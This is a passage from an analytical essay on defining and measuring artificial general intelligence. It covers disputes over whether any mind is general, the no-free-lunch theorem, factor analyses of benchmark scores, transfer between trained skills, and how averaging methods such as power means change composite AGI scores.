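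Another participant separated generality from intelligence. He argued that someone with a PhD is more intelligent than a child but no more general. He made the same comparison between people and chimpanzees, and thought that even mice are general, just not very clever. In his view, an animal is general because it constantly predicts what it will sense next, acts on the prediction in real time and learns when the prediction is wrong. A mouse can do this anywhere, whereas a language model works through text, which is a much narrower channel.

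*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) takes the opposite position, arguing from Chollet's definition that a more intelligent system is also more general, because learning more efficiently lets it acquire a broader range of skills. A chimpanzee will never learn algebra, no matter how much teaching it gets, so it seems to differ from humans in the range of what it can learn as well as in how fast it learns.

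The example of the PhD is harder to settle because the adult and the child differ in several ways. The adult has more skills and is better at most of them. She can also solve many unfamiliar problems that the child can't, although much of this ability comes from knowledge, which Chollet's formula would count as priors. The child may pick up the accent of a new language more easily. Calling one of them "more general" hides these differences, which would be clear from separate measurements of how many skills each has, how good she is at them, and how quickly she learns new ones.

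The same distinctions apply to robots. *Physical AI*, a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory dated 19 October 2026, treats "Physical AGI" as the ultimate goal of AI that acts in the physical world. Its chapter on Physical AGI covers core capabilities, generalisation in open-world settings and autonomous evolution under separate headings. A household robot might do 200 chores deftly but get stuck in a kitchen where the cupboard doors slide instead of swinging open. Its owner could not have predicted this failure from the number of chores it could do or how well it did them.

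## The case against generality as a standard

The definitions so far disagree about what generality is, but they all treat it as the thing to measure. Some researchers think this is a mistake because no mind is general, including the human mind. One of them, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 15 December 2025) that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". Two months later, he and three colleagues published a full version of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which proposes replacing AGI with a different goal.

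### Are people specialists?

People who call human intelligence general may mean that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, walking and reasoning abstractly. Or they may mean that people can specialise in any task, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues reject both claims, arguing that evolution adapted people to the tasks that mattered to survival, and that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

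Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. He shows as well as anyone how far a human can adapt to chess. Yet writing a program that plays much better is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it.

But the chess example concerns proficiency, not breadth. Nearly anyone can learn to play, though even the best human players are far weaker than machines. Echolocation, which the paper also mentions, is a better example of a missing skill. The paper's broader claim is that people can't adapt "at a high level" to many tasks that mattered little in evolution. Millions of people have learned calculus, programming or how to fly a plane, so the claim is plausible only if "a high level" means something like the level of the best machines. People do badly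 at many things by that standard, but they can still do a very wide range of them.

### Three tests for a definition

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, a useful definition has to be feasible, meaning a system could meet it, at least in theory. It has to be internally consistent, so a definition that claims generality must describe something general. It also has to be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They find that the best-known definitions each fail at least one of these requirements.

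| Definition | Test it fails | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | feasible | no finite system could do well in every computable environment |
| Morris and colleagues: broad range and high performance | feasible | finite resources can't provide so many finished skills |
| *A Definition of AGI*: matching a well-educated adult | consistent | human cognition isn't general |
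| Chollet: skill-acquisition efficiency | consistent | he admits that people are general only in a limited sense |
| OpenAI: outperforming people at most valuable work | consistent, assessable | it covers only paid work, and the list of tasks keeps growing |

OpenAI's definition fails two tests because the paper lists it twice, once crediting it to Morris and colleagues by mistake.

The verdict on Morris and colleagues' own definition is the least convincing. The test requires only that a machine meeting the definition be possible in theory. No single person matches skilled adults at most cognitive tasks, but a large enough group of people does, and their brains use finite resources, so a machine could in theory do the same.

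The charges of inconsistency depend on taking "general" to mean unlimited. In ordinary use, the word allows for limits. A general store is more general than a bakery even though it doesn't sell aircraft. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and answer that wording matters when it describes the goal of a whole field. If researchers take people as the model of generality, they may aim only to imitate people and neglect valuable tasks that no person can do. That is a good reason not to limit AI to what people can do, but it doesn't make the human range of tasks a bad test of breadth.

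### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

The proposed alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is a system that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. It doesn't need to have the skills for these tasks in advance, and is measured by how fast it acquires them.

The case against generality as a standard rests on the advantages of specialisation. A system that puts all its resources into one task can usually do it better than a system that divides them among many. Training on several tasks at once can also cause "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes a system worse at another. AlphaFold became so accurate at predicting the shapes of proteins because its developers designed and trained it for that purpose. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people should use separate AI systems for tasks as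 different as predicting protein shapes and folding laundry.

They allow one exception, which is that a broad system might match the specialists if it developed specialised parts of its own. Some large models already send different queries to different subsets of their parameters. The exception is a large concession, since the owner of such a system would still have one machine that could both predict protein structures and fold laundry. LeCun and Manyika (2026) likewise describe the models that work well for proteins as "really specialized" but mention a hope that more generic ones will follow.

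SAI itself does only moderately well on the three tests. It is more feasible than requiring a system to have every skill at once, because the system can learn each skill when it needs it. But requiring it to exceed humans at "any task" is too strong, since no machine can outperform a careful adult at noughts and crosses, where perfect play always leads to a draw. SAI passes the consistency test because its definition doesn't use the word "general". Yet it covers everything people can do and more, so by ordinary standards a system that met it would be more general than any person.

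Assessment is the most serious difficulty. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined and say that their argument is largely independent of how it is defined. But the definition can determine which system counts as more adaptable. Suppose system X needs 2 days to learn a new language and 20 to learn a new laboratory technique, while system Y needs 10 days for each. If the two tasks matter equally, Y is faster, with an average of 10 days to X's 11. If languages get three quarters of the weight, X is faster, with an average of 6.5 days to Y's 10. They criticise performance tests for needing an endless list of tasks, but a test of adaptation speed also needs a list.

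Measuring only how fast a system learns also favors systems with built-in skills, because they would seem to learn those skills instantly. Chollet's measure corrects for this, but the metric proposed for SAI does not.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The argument that true generality is infeasible draws on the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready published a version for optimisation in 1997. For learning, the theorem means that no method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

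For example, suppose four closed boxes each contain a red or a blue ball, so there are 16 possible arrangements. A learner opens three boxes and guesses the colour in the fourth. One learner always guesses the colour it has seen more often, and another always guesses the other colour. Whatever the first three balls are, the fourth is red in one of the two remaining arrangements and blue in the other. Both learners, and any other learner, are therefore right in eight of the 16 arrangements.

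Now suppose a factory fills all the boxes in each set with the same colour, so only two arrangements ever occur. The first learner is then always right and the second is always wrong.

The theorem doesn't apply to the factory because it assumes that every possible arrangement counts equally. Under the theorem, learners are also scored only on cases they haven't seen. With 20 boxes there are more than a million arrangements, and nearly all of them have no pattern that a learner could use. The real world has patterns that last, such as dropped cups falling, and a learner that expects them to continue will do better at almost any real task than one that expects them to stop.

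The theorem shows that a learner can be general only over some set of problems. *The Relativity of AGI* accordingly argues that any claim of general learning presupposes a structured distribution of tasks. But the theorem doesn't show how narrow the set has to be, or that one learner can't beat another at every problem people actually face. It also doesn't rule out measuring ability over all computable environments if some are weighted more heavily than others, as in Legg and Hutter's scale.

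Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. But the argument assumes that learning one task doesn't help with any others, whereas someone who learns arithmetic can use it in carpentry, accounting and chemistry.

### What *The Relativity of AGI* proves

*The Relativity of AGI*, published in January 2026, builds the dependence on tasks into its definition. In its notation, AGI(*A* | *T*, μ, Π, *B*) means that a system *A* is an AGI relative to four things. *T* is the set of tasks, μ is how often each one comes up, Π is the way of scoring performance, and *B* is a budget of computing, memory, time, examples and tools. The system must satisfy nine conditions, including breadth and transfer. Breadth means reaching a required score on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the tasks, where δ is the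 allowed failure rate. Transfer means that experience with some tasks improves performance on new ones, which would exclude a bundle of unrelated programs.

The first theorem is that a system can be an AGI for one distribution of tasks and not for another. The proof uses two distributions with one task each, one that the system does well and one that it does badly. This shows that the definition depends on the task distribution μ, but it doesn't show whether two *reasonable* distributions would lead to different verdicts.

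The paper also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy a system's status as an AGI, which is more than its proof shows. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks. A system that fails none would lose its status only if more than 10% of the tasks were replaced with ones it fails, which is not a small change. If the system already failed 9%, replacing a little over 1% would be enough. This problem is common to thresholds and mainly affects systems close to the limit. A similar proof about robustness works only if the definition tolerates no failures. The theorem on transfer limits how far a system's average score on its training tasks can be expected to differ from its average over the whole distribution, but it doesn't limit how much the system can transfer.

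The most striking claim is that no computable procedure can certify AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can always determine correctly from a program's code whether it behaves that way. But the theorem applies to programs that may run forever, while the paper's agents have limited budgets. If the list of tasks is also finite, a tester could in principle run each agent on every task to find out whether it qualifies. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every program. Programmers often prove that particular programs will eventually stop, for example, although no method can determine this for all programs.

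The paper concludes that a claim of AGI is undefined unless it specifies the tasks and the rest. This is good advice for anyone writing a contract or a benchmark, but it is too strict for ordinary speech, in which people usually have a rough range of human tasks in mind. Some comparisons also don't depend on the distribution μ. If one system does at least as well as another at every task in *T*, its average is at least as high for every μ.

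### Abilities that conflict

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners because their minds are changing so fast. She expects similar limits in machines.

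The possible conflict between learning and planning is a stronger objection than the no-free-lunch theorem in one respect, because both abilities matter in the real world. If they conflict, no system can reach the highest possible level of both, and a single number for general intelligence would hide the trade-off. But a mind can still have a useful amount of both, as most adults do. A machine might also avoid some conflicts by keeping a stable planner and a fast learner as separate parts, though making them work together could have its own drawbacks.

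Gopnik also called AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) observes that AI companies have used their quest for AGI to win investment and charm policymakers. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had earlier complained that the term belittled researchers with narrower aims. Some of their work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance the field. These are reasons to be suspicious of how people use the term, but they don't show that it is meaningless, because a company could exploit a meaningful term just as easily.

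### General or universal?

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X to LeCun's podcast comments. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both sides. Hassabis wrote that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but argued that brains are "extremely general" because they are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. In theory, such a system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data.

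Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people aren't general in either sense. Even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Their argument is stronger here. With enough time and memory, an ordinary laptop could also carry out any computation, but that doesn't make it intelligent, because someone still has to do the hard part of finding the right program. Hassabis's own definition of AGI doesn't need the Turing machine, since it covers a finite range of abilities. In February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*, he described AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can".

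Hassabis's reply about chess is more persuasive. LeCun had said that people are terrible at chess because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves. Hassabis answered that it is amazing people could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

A comparison with chimpanzees supports the same point without assuming that any mind is perfectly general. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet people learn far more kinds of things. People are better than chimpanzees at shipbuilding, metalwork and mathematics, which suggests that these activities share some underlying mental work. Whatever explains the difference seems worth naming, and "general intelligence" is a reasonable name.

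People chose the activities in this comparison, as the sceptics can point out, but the gap doesn't depend on a careful choice. People would still be far ahead if the list replaced mathematics and metalwork with farming, medicine and navigation.

People can count as generally intelligent even though some simple program can always beat them at something. Suppose someone picks a long random string of letters and publishes only its hash, a value that is easy to compute from the string but practically impossible to reverse. A trivial program that stores the string can output it, while even the cleverest possible mind without access to the string can't work it out. If every such failure counted against generality, nothing would be general, and the word would no longer distinguish people from chimpanzees.

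Much of the remaining disagreement with LeCun is about terminology. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said Meta preferred the term "Advanced Machine Intelligence" because human intelligence is "quite specialized". But he accepts that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. Most people would call such a machine an AGI, as the forum discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* points out.

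## Which skills count as distinct

People are so far ahead of chimpanzees that we can compare the two without an exact list of skills. Two AI systems are often much closer, so which one looks better can depend on how a tester divides their abilities into skills.

Suppose system X scores 90% on mathematics and 30% on both language and vision, while system Y scores 60% on all three. Across the three skills, X averages 50% and Y averages 60%. If the tester splits mathematics into arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and each system keeps its mathematics score on all five, X averages about 73% over the seven skills ((5 × 90 + 2 × 30) / 7) and Y still averages 60%. X now ranks higher, although neither system has changed. If *w* is the fraction of listed skills that are mathematical, X averages 30 + 60*w* percent, so it beats Y whenever more than half of the listed skills are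 mathematical.

Splitting skills also changes the result if we count the skills passed instead of averaging the scores. With a pass mark of 50%, X has one skill out of three before the split and five out of seven after it.

### Gato's 604 tasks

DeepMind's Gato is a single neural network that can play video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) reported training it on 604 distinct tasks. On more than 450 of them, it scored over half as well as an expert, usually a specialised program trained for that task. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* described the tasks as just over 600 capabilities, and asked whether a general intelligence would need thousands or millions of capabilities and whether anyone could list them all.

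The 604 tasks are less varied than the number suggests.

| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Navigation and other tasks in 3D scenes (DM Lab) | 254 |
| Moving simulated bodies (four versions of DM Control Suite) | 110 |
| Atari games | 79 |
| Following instructions in a grid world (BabyAI) | 46 |
| Handling objects with a simulated robot arm (Meta-World) | 45 |
| Moving simulated bodies of other designs (Modular RL) | 38 |
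| Five smaller groups of games and robot tasks | 24 |
| Collections of text and images | 8 |

Grouped this way, the 596 games and control tasks form only 11 families, one of which accounts for 42% of the list. A collection of web pages, books, news articles and computer code counts as a single task, just as Pong does. If Reed and colleagues had divided text as finely as Atari, language might have dominated the list. The number 604 mostly reflects how researchers had divided up Gato's training data, although Gato was much broader than a chess program.

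### Subjects, occupations and knowledge

School subjects and occupations provide existing lists of skills that were not designed to make an AI system look good. But each occupation combines several skills. A nurse, for example, calculates doses, draws blood and calms frightened patients. Many occupations also share skills, so a system that writes good emails would get some credit for the same skill in hundreds of jobs.

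Subjects have a similar problem, because models' scores on tests in the same subject aren't always strongly correlated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests, most of them taken from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Scores on two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam had a correlation of only 0.35, while scores on questions about law, business ethics and philosophy had a correlation of 0.98 with scores on questions about medicine, ageing and sexuality. The mathematics sets had only 51 and 41 questions, and chance has more effect on short tests, but correcting for the resulting unreliability would raise the correlation only to about 0.44.

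Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* sorts tests into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation is 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different ones. A model's score on one mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on another mathematics test only slightly better than it predicts its rank on a coding test.

A more principled rule is that two tasks belong to the same skill if they require the same knowledge or mental operations. This explains why reading a French novel and translating a French contract seem closely related. The rule is hard to apply because the same task can often be solved in different ways. A child may work out 7 × 8 by adding sevens, while an adult remembers the answer. A model may solve a puzzle by reasoning or by recalling a solution it has seen.

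Even specialists disagree about what a test requires. In HellaSwag, a model picks which of four sentences most plausibly continues a short description of an everyday scene. Ilić and Gignac classified it as a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, while *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) classified it as a test of knowledge. In Ilić and Gignac's data, HellaSwag scores correlated at 0.95 with scores on a reading comprehension test, but at only 0.45 with scores on one of the other two reasoning tests.

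### Correlations between models

Researchers can group tests statistically, without judging their content. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* starts with data on 577 models and 50 benchmarks, and treats two benchmarks as similar if the same models do well on both and badly on both. If two tests always rank models in the same order, counting them as two skills seems to add nothing.

According to *AI Cartography* (2026), many leaderboards assume the opposite, that each benchmark measures an ability of its own and that these abilities are uncorrelated. The evidence is strongly against this assumption. Nearly every study finds that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Besides factor analysis, researchers use a related method called principal component analysis. Its first component is the weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the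 variation between models. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

For five tests with correlations of 0.71, the share is about 77%. For five unrelated tests it would still be 20%, so percentages from different numbers of tests are not strictly comparable.

The earliest of these studies, by Burnell and Hao's team, found three factors in the scores of 29 models on HELM, a public set of tests. The team interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The statistical fit was poor, as the team expected with so few models, but a second method suited to small samples gave similar factors.

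Ilić and Gignac expected to find a general factor and four narrower abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. That model failed because it gave negative values for some quantities that can't be negative. A model with a general factor and one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading, fitted the data acceptably. The average correlation between their tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people.

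*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, and interpreted it partly as a weakness of the tests, many of which measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a second of borderline significance. Models that scored high on the second were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

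The most detailed study of how the general factor has changed is *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the possible scores were available. His main analysis therefore uses five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science, and the 19 models with scores on all of them.

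| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | three factors, which together explain 82% of the variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | a general factor (66%) and one narrower factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | one factor (75%) |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | up to 39 | a first component (about half) and a borderline second |
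| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | one component (90%) |

### Has the general factor weakened?

Later models are better at nearly everything, which would create correlations even if the skills had nothing else in common. Krakauer therefore subtracted from each model's score the score expected from its release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive, so progress over time explains part of the general factor but not most of it.

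Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as companies have specialised. On four of the benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. The 64% figure is very weak evidence. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models at random, which destroys any real relationship, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty. Chance can produce such a figure even more easily with four models. The fall from 92% to 80% rests on more data but could have another cause. As models approach full marks on a test, the remaining differences between them are mostly noise, so correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

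Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is the correlations between the five benchmarks after he subtracts the general factor. Seven of the ten become negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, and he concludes that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces most of this effect. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model above its own general level on one test must be below it on others. With five tests, this alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The differences among the ten correlations are more informative than their average. Competition mathematics still correlates with advanced science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which may be a sign of two narrower abilities. However, none of his significance tests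 confirmed a second factor.

### What a general factor would mean for separate skills

If one factor explained all the variation, a single well-made test would rank models in the same order as 100 tests. The choice between three skills and seven would also matter less, because there would hardly ever be systems like X, which is far above Y in one skill and far below it in the others.

The actual correlations leave plenty of room for exceptions. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, scores on a typical test had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.73, a prediction of a model's score on one test based on its score on another will typically be off by about 14 points, compared with 20 for always guessing the average.

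Models can have very uneven skills even when there is a strong general factor, because the factor describes differences between models, not the level that any of them reaches. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on mathematics, and 10%, 20% and 30% on vision. The correlation is exactly 1, and one factor explains all the variation between the models, yet each is 60 points worse at vision than at mathematics.

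Ilić and Gignac mention a proposal to define AGI by the general factor rather than by human-level ability. This definition would match how psychologists use "general intelligence", but it could apply to a population of very weak models whose scores rise and fall together. It also wouldn't show whether a particular system is general. Ilić and Gignac call the factor they found "artificial general ability" instead, and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill that the models acquired through training.

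A high correlation between two skills doesn't prove that they are the same skill. Arms and legs are different limbs, even though people with long arms tend to have long legs.

### Other causes of the correlations

Krakauer distinguishes two senses of a general factor, a statistical summary of test scores and a single capacity that causes good scores. The summary can exist without the capacity, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. He held that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small processes. Suppose there are 100 unrelated processes and each test uses 50 of them at random. Any two tests share about 25, so their correlation is about 0.5, similar to the correlations between human test scores. With ten such tests, the first principal component would explain 55% of the variation, although no single process affects them all.

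Money is a more mundane explanation for why AI models that are good at one skill tend to be good at others. Customers want models that can do many things, so a company may work separately on coding, mathematics and vision. The companies with the most money and computing power would then do best at all of them. Similarly, rich schools may have better swimming teams and better orchestras, even though swimming practice doesn't improve violin playing. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores would look much the same whether developers improve one underlying ability or pay for each improvement separately. It considers the second component slight evidence that they pay for each separately, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

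Size and shared training data could have similar effects. In the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, the logarithm of a model's size had a correlation of 0.70 with the comprehension factor, higher than with either of the other factors. Adjusting for release date doesn't remove the influence of size, because companies release large and small models at the same time. Most language models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If that text covers both law and medicine, a model that absorbs more of it will improve at both.

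The results also depend on which models and tests a study includes. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models, many just slight variations on one another. They got similar results with samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591, so near-duplicates probably don't explain their general factor. But none of their tests measured vision, short-term memory or speed, and they accept that this narrow selection may have inflated the factor. The 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues might not have found a separate language-modelling factor without its four tests of that ability. Adding people to the sample makes a bigger difference. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for AI models, so a single scale of difficulty no longer works. The paper therefore tries four scales.

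Finally, a correlation between skills across models doesn't show how the parts within one model are organized. Models could consist of separate programs, like MIRI's Kludge AI, and their scores would still be correlated because extra hardware improves many of the programs at once. Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model has to the same degree, even if all their skills depend on it. Similarly, if every phone had the same battery, the battery would explain none of the differences between phones, although they all need it to work. To learn about the parts, researchers have to intervene, for example by disabling some of them and seeing which skills fail together.

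### Training one skill and measuring the others

Another kind of experiment could test whether a model's skills depend on a common ability or are improved separately by developers. Researchers would make several copies of one model, give each the same amount of training on a different skill, and test every copy on every skill. An extra copy should train on something irrelevant as a control, since any additional training might improve how a model lays out its answers. Scores should rise on every skill if the skills depend on a common ability and the training improves it, but only on the trained skill if they are separate.

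*Breaking Barriers* (2025) uses a similar design. It compares 18 existing models with the versions they came from. Because developers had trained the 18 models in different ways, often on several subjects at once, it also trains three models from the same starting point with the same settings, each on a single subject.

This kind of experiment also provides a fourth rule for telling skills apart, which counts two skills as the same if training on one improves the other. It is the most attractive of the four because it relies on a causal connection instead of labels or correlations. The results so far come mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They show that skills overlap. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training a small model on algorithmic puzzles improved its results by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry,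 though it had practised neither.

But the connection may work in only one direction. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training a model on any of four subjects raised its mathematics test score by about 20 percentage points, while its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly when it trained on those subjects. Logic training therefore helps mathematics much more than mathematics training helps logic, and it is unclear under the rule whether the two count as one skill or two.

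Training on one skill may also improve a second by bringing out knowledge the model already had. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, coding and science benefited most from training on other subjects, and suggests that the models already had deep knowledge of these three. Even within mathematics, scores on easier tests improved readily while scores on a harder one improved much less. In *REASONING GYM*, a model trained on games got 21.8% better at algebra despite doing poorly at the games themselves. It may have learned to satisfy several constraints at once, as the paper suggests, or just to work through problems more carefully.

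A lack of improvement is also ambiguous. Someone who memorises chess openings gets better only at chess, but this doesn't show that chess and mathematics have no ability in common. The training method also affects the result. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared models trained only on mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept a fairly even range of other skills, while models trained to imitate worked examples got worse at some.

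Whether two skills count as distinct also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the same mathematics training changed the performance of Qwen3 and Gemma-3 in opposite directions on many other tasks. Two skills might therefore count as one in Qwen3 but as separate skills in Gemma-3, so no single list of skills based on this rule would suit every system.

Classifying skills by subject or occupation is still good enough for an employer who wants to know what work a system can do. But judging how broad a system is also requires knowing how it acquired its skills. If training X on algebra alone had raised its scores in geometry, probability and calculus just as much, its five mathematical skills would be weak evidence of breadth, and it would be fairer to count them as one. If X's developers had to train each skill separately, counting five would be more reasonable,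 though the need for separate training would make X look more like a collection of specialised programs.

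## Combining breadth and proficiency in one measure

Testers who agree on a list of skills must still decide whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This choice can greatly change the overall score. As percentages of full marks, GPT-5's scores on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, with the zero for storing long-term memories. Their arithmetic mean (the sum divided by ten) is 57, but their geometric mean (the tenth root of the product) is 0 because one score is zero.

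If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 10, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 58, and the geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 49.

The arithmetic mean allows full compensation, since a ten-point gain in one score offsets a ten-point loss in another. The geometric mean allows some compensation between scores above zero, since doubling one offsets halving another, but a single zero makes the mean zero regardless of the other scores.

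### From the average to the weakest score

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, so an average that lets strengths hide failures overstates progress. He uses a family of averages called power means, which includes both of the averages above. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the power mean with exponent *p* is:

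*M*(*p*) = [ (*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n* ]^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and lower exponents give more weight to low scores. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, so its limit as *p* approaches 0, the geometric mean, is used there. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

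Fourati plots the power mean for every exponent *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the curve, which is the area under it divided by its width.

| Exponent | Scores of 80 and 20 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 50 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 40 | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| **Area measure** | **40** | **7** | **24** |

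Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58 rather than 57, which makes little difference. GPT-5 is more than halfway to a perfect score by the arithmetic mean, but less than a quarter of the way by the area measure. The area measure also separates the imaginary systems A and B, which both average 40%. A scores 40% on everything, so its curve is flat and its area score is also 40. B has four perfect scores and six zeros, which give it an area score of about 8.

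GPT-5's geometric mean in the table is 16, even though one of its scores is zero, because Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. Otherwise a single zero would make the whole mean zero. He suggests treating this floor as the smallest competence a test could detect, but no memory test can distinguish a millionth of full marks from nothing. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 and its area score about 36. The area score also depends on the range of exponents, and would be about 46 if the range ran from 0 to 1. The score of 24 therefore depends on the method at least as much as the score of 57 does.

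Fourati offers some support from other tests. On ARC-AGI-2, one version of GPT-5 solved about 18% of the puzzles and another about 10%, which is closer to its score of 24 than to 58. GPT-4's score of 7 is close to the 6% it got on a hard reasoning test. This is weak evidence, because easier questions would have raised the models' percentages without making the models more general.

A strict average also makes the overall score depend more on how skills are divided. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but zero for adapting to a change of rules, one of the five parts of that skill. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean of the five parts would reduce the 70% to 19% if each part keeps its original weight, or to about 5% if they count equally. The more finely a tester divides skills, the more likely one part is to score close to zero and lower the overall score.

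Hard tests cause a similar problem. Fourati also applies his method to 17 published benchmarks, on which GPT-5.1 has an arithmetic mean of 58 and a harmonic mean of about 11. The model scored 1% on one of them, a set of very difficult math contest problems. Removing that test would raise the arithmetic mean only to 62 but the harmonic mean to 28. Most people would fail those problems too, so the low score is weak evidence of a gap in general intelligence. Fourati warns that any overall score depends on the tests included, and a strict average such as the harmonic mean increases that dependence.

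### The case for compensation

A strict average gives very low scores to people who lack an entire ability. The person blind from birth in the earlier example, who could reach 86% on the AGI Score, would have a geometric mean of 0 and an area score of about 36, below the 40 of system A, which does everything poorly. Ranking her below A seems wrong for a measure of general intelligence. Someone with severe amnesia but full marks for everything else would score little better.

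Fourati replies, in effect, that abilities depend on one another. He cites research on children in which limited working memory and slow processing can hold back reasoning. But if poor memory makes someone reason badly, their reasoning score is already lower, so an extra penalty for imbalance partly counts the same weakness twice. He also points out that people who do well in one ability tend to do well in others, but this correlation doesn't show that one ability needs the other.

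Whether strengths in some abilities can compensate for weaknesses in others depends on how many abilities each task needs. If a system's scores are treated as chances of success, and tasks that each need only one ability are spread evenly over the ten, the arithmetic mean of the scores is the share of tasks the system would complete. For GPT-5, this is 57%. If each task needs two different abilities at once, with every pair equally common and the chances independent, GPT-5 would complete about 31%. If every task needs all ten, it would complete none.

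In real work, some abilities are essential and others are not. A translator can do a great deal without spatial skills, while a project manager who forgets every meeting will fail however well she writes. A strict average suits a job in which every ability is indispensable, but no single exponent is right for intelligence in general.

### Success at each level of difficulty

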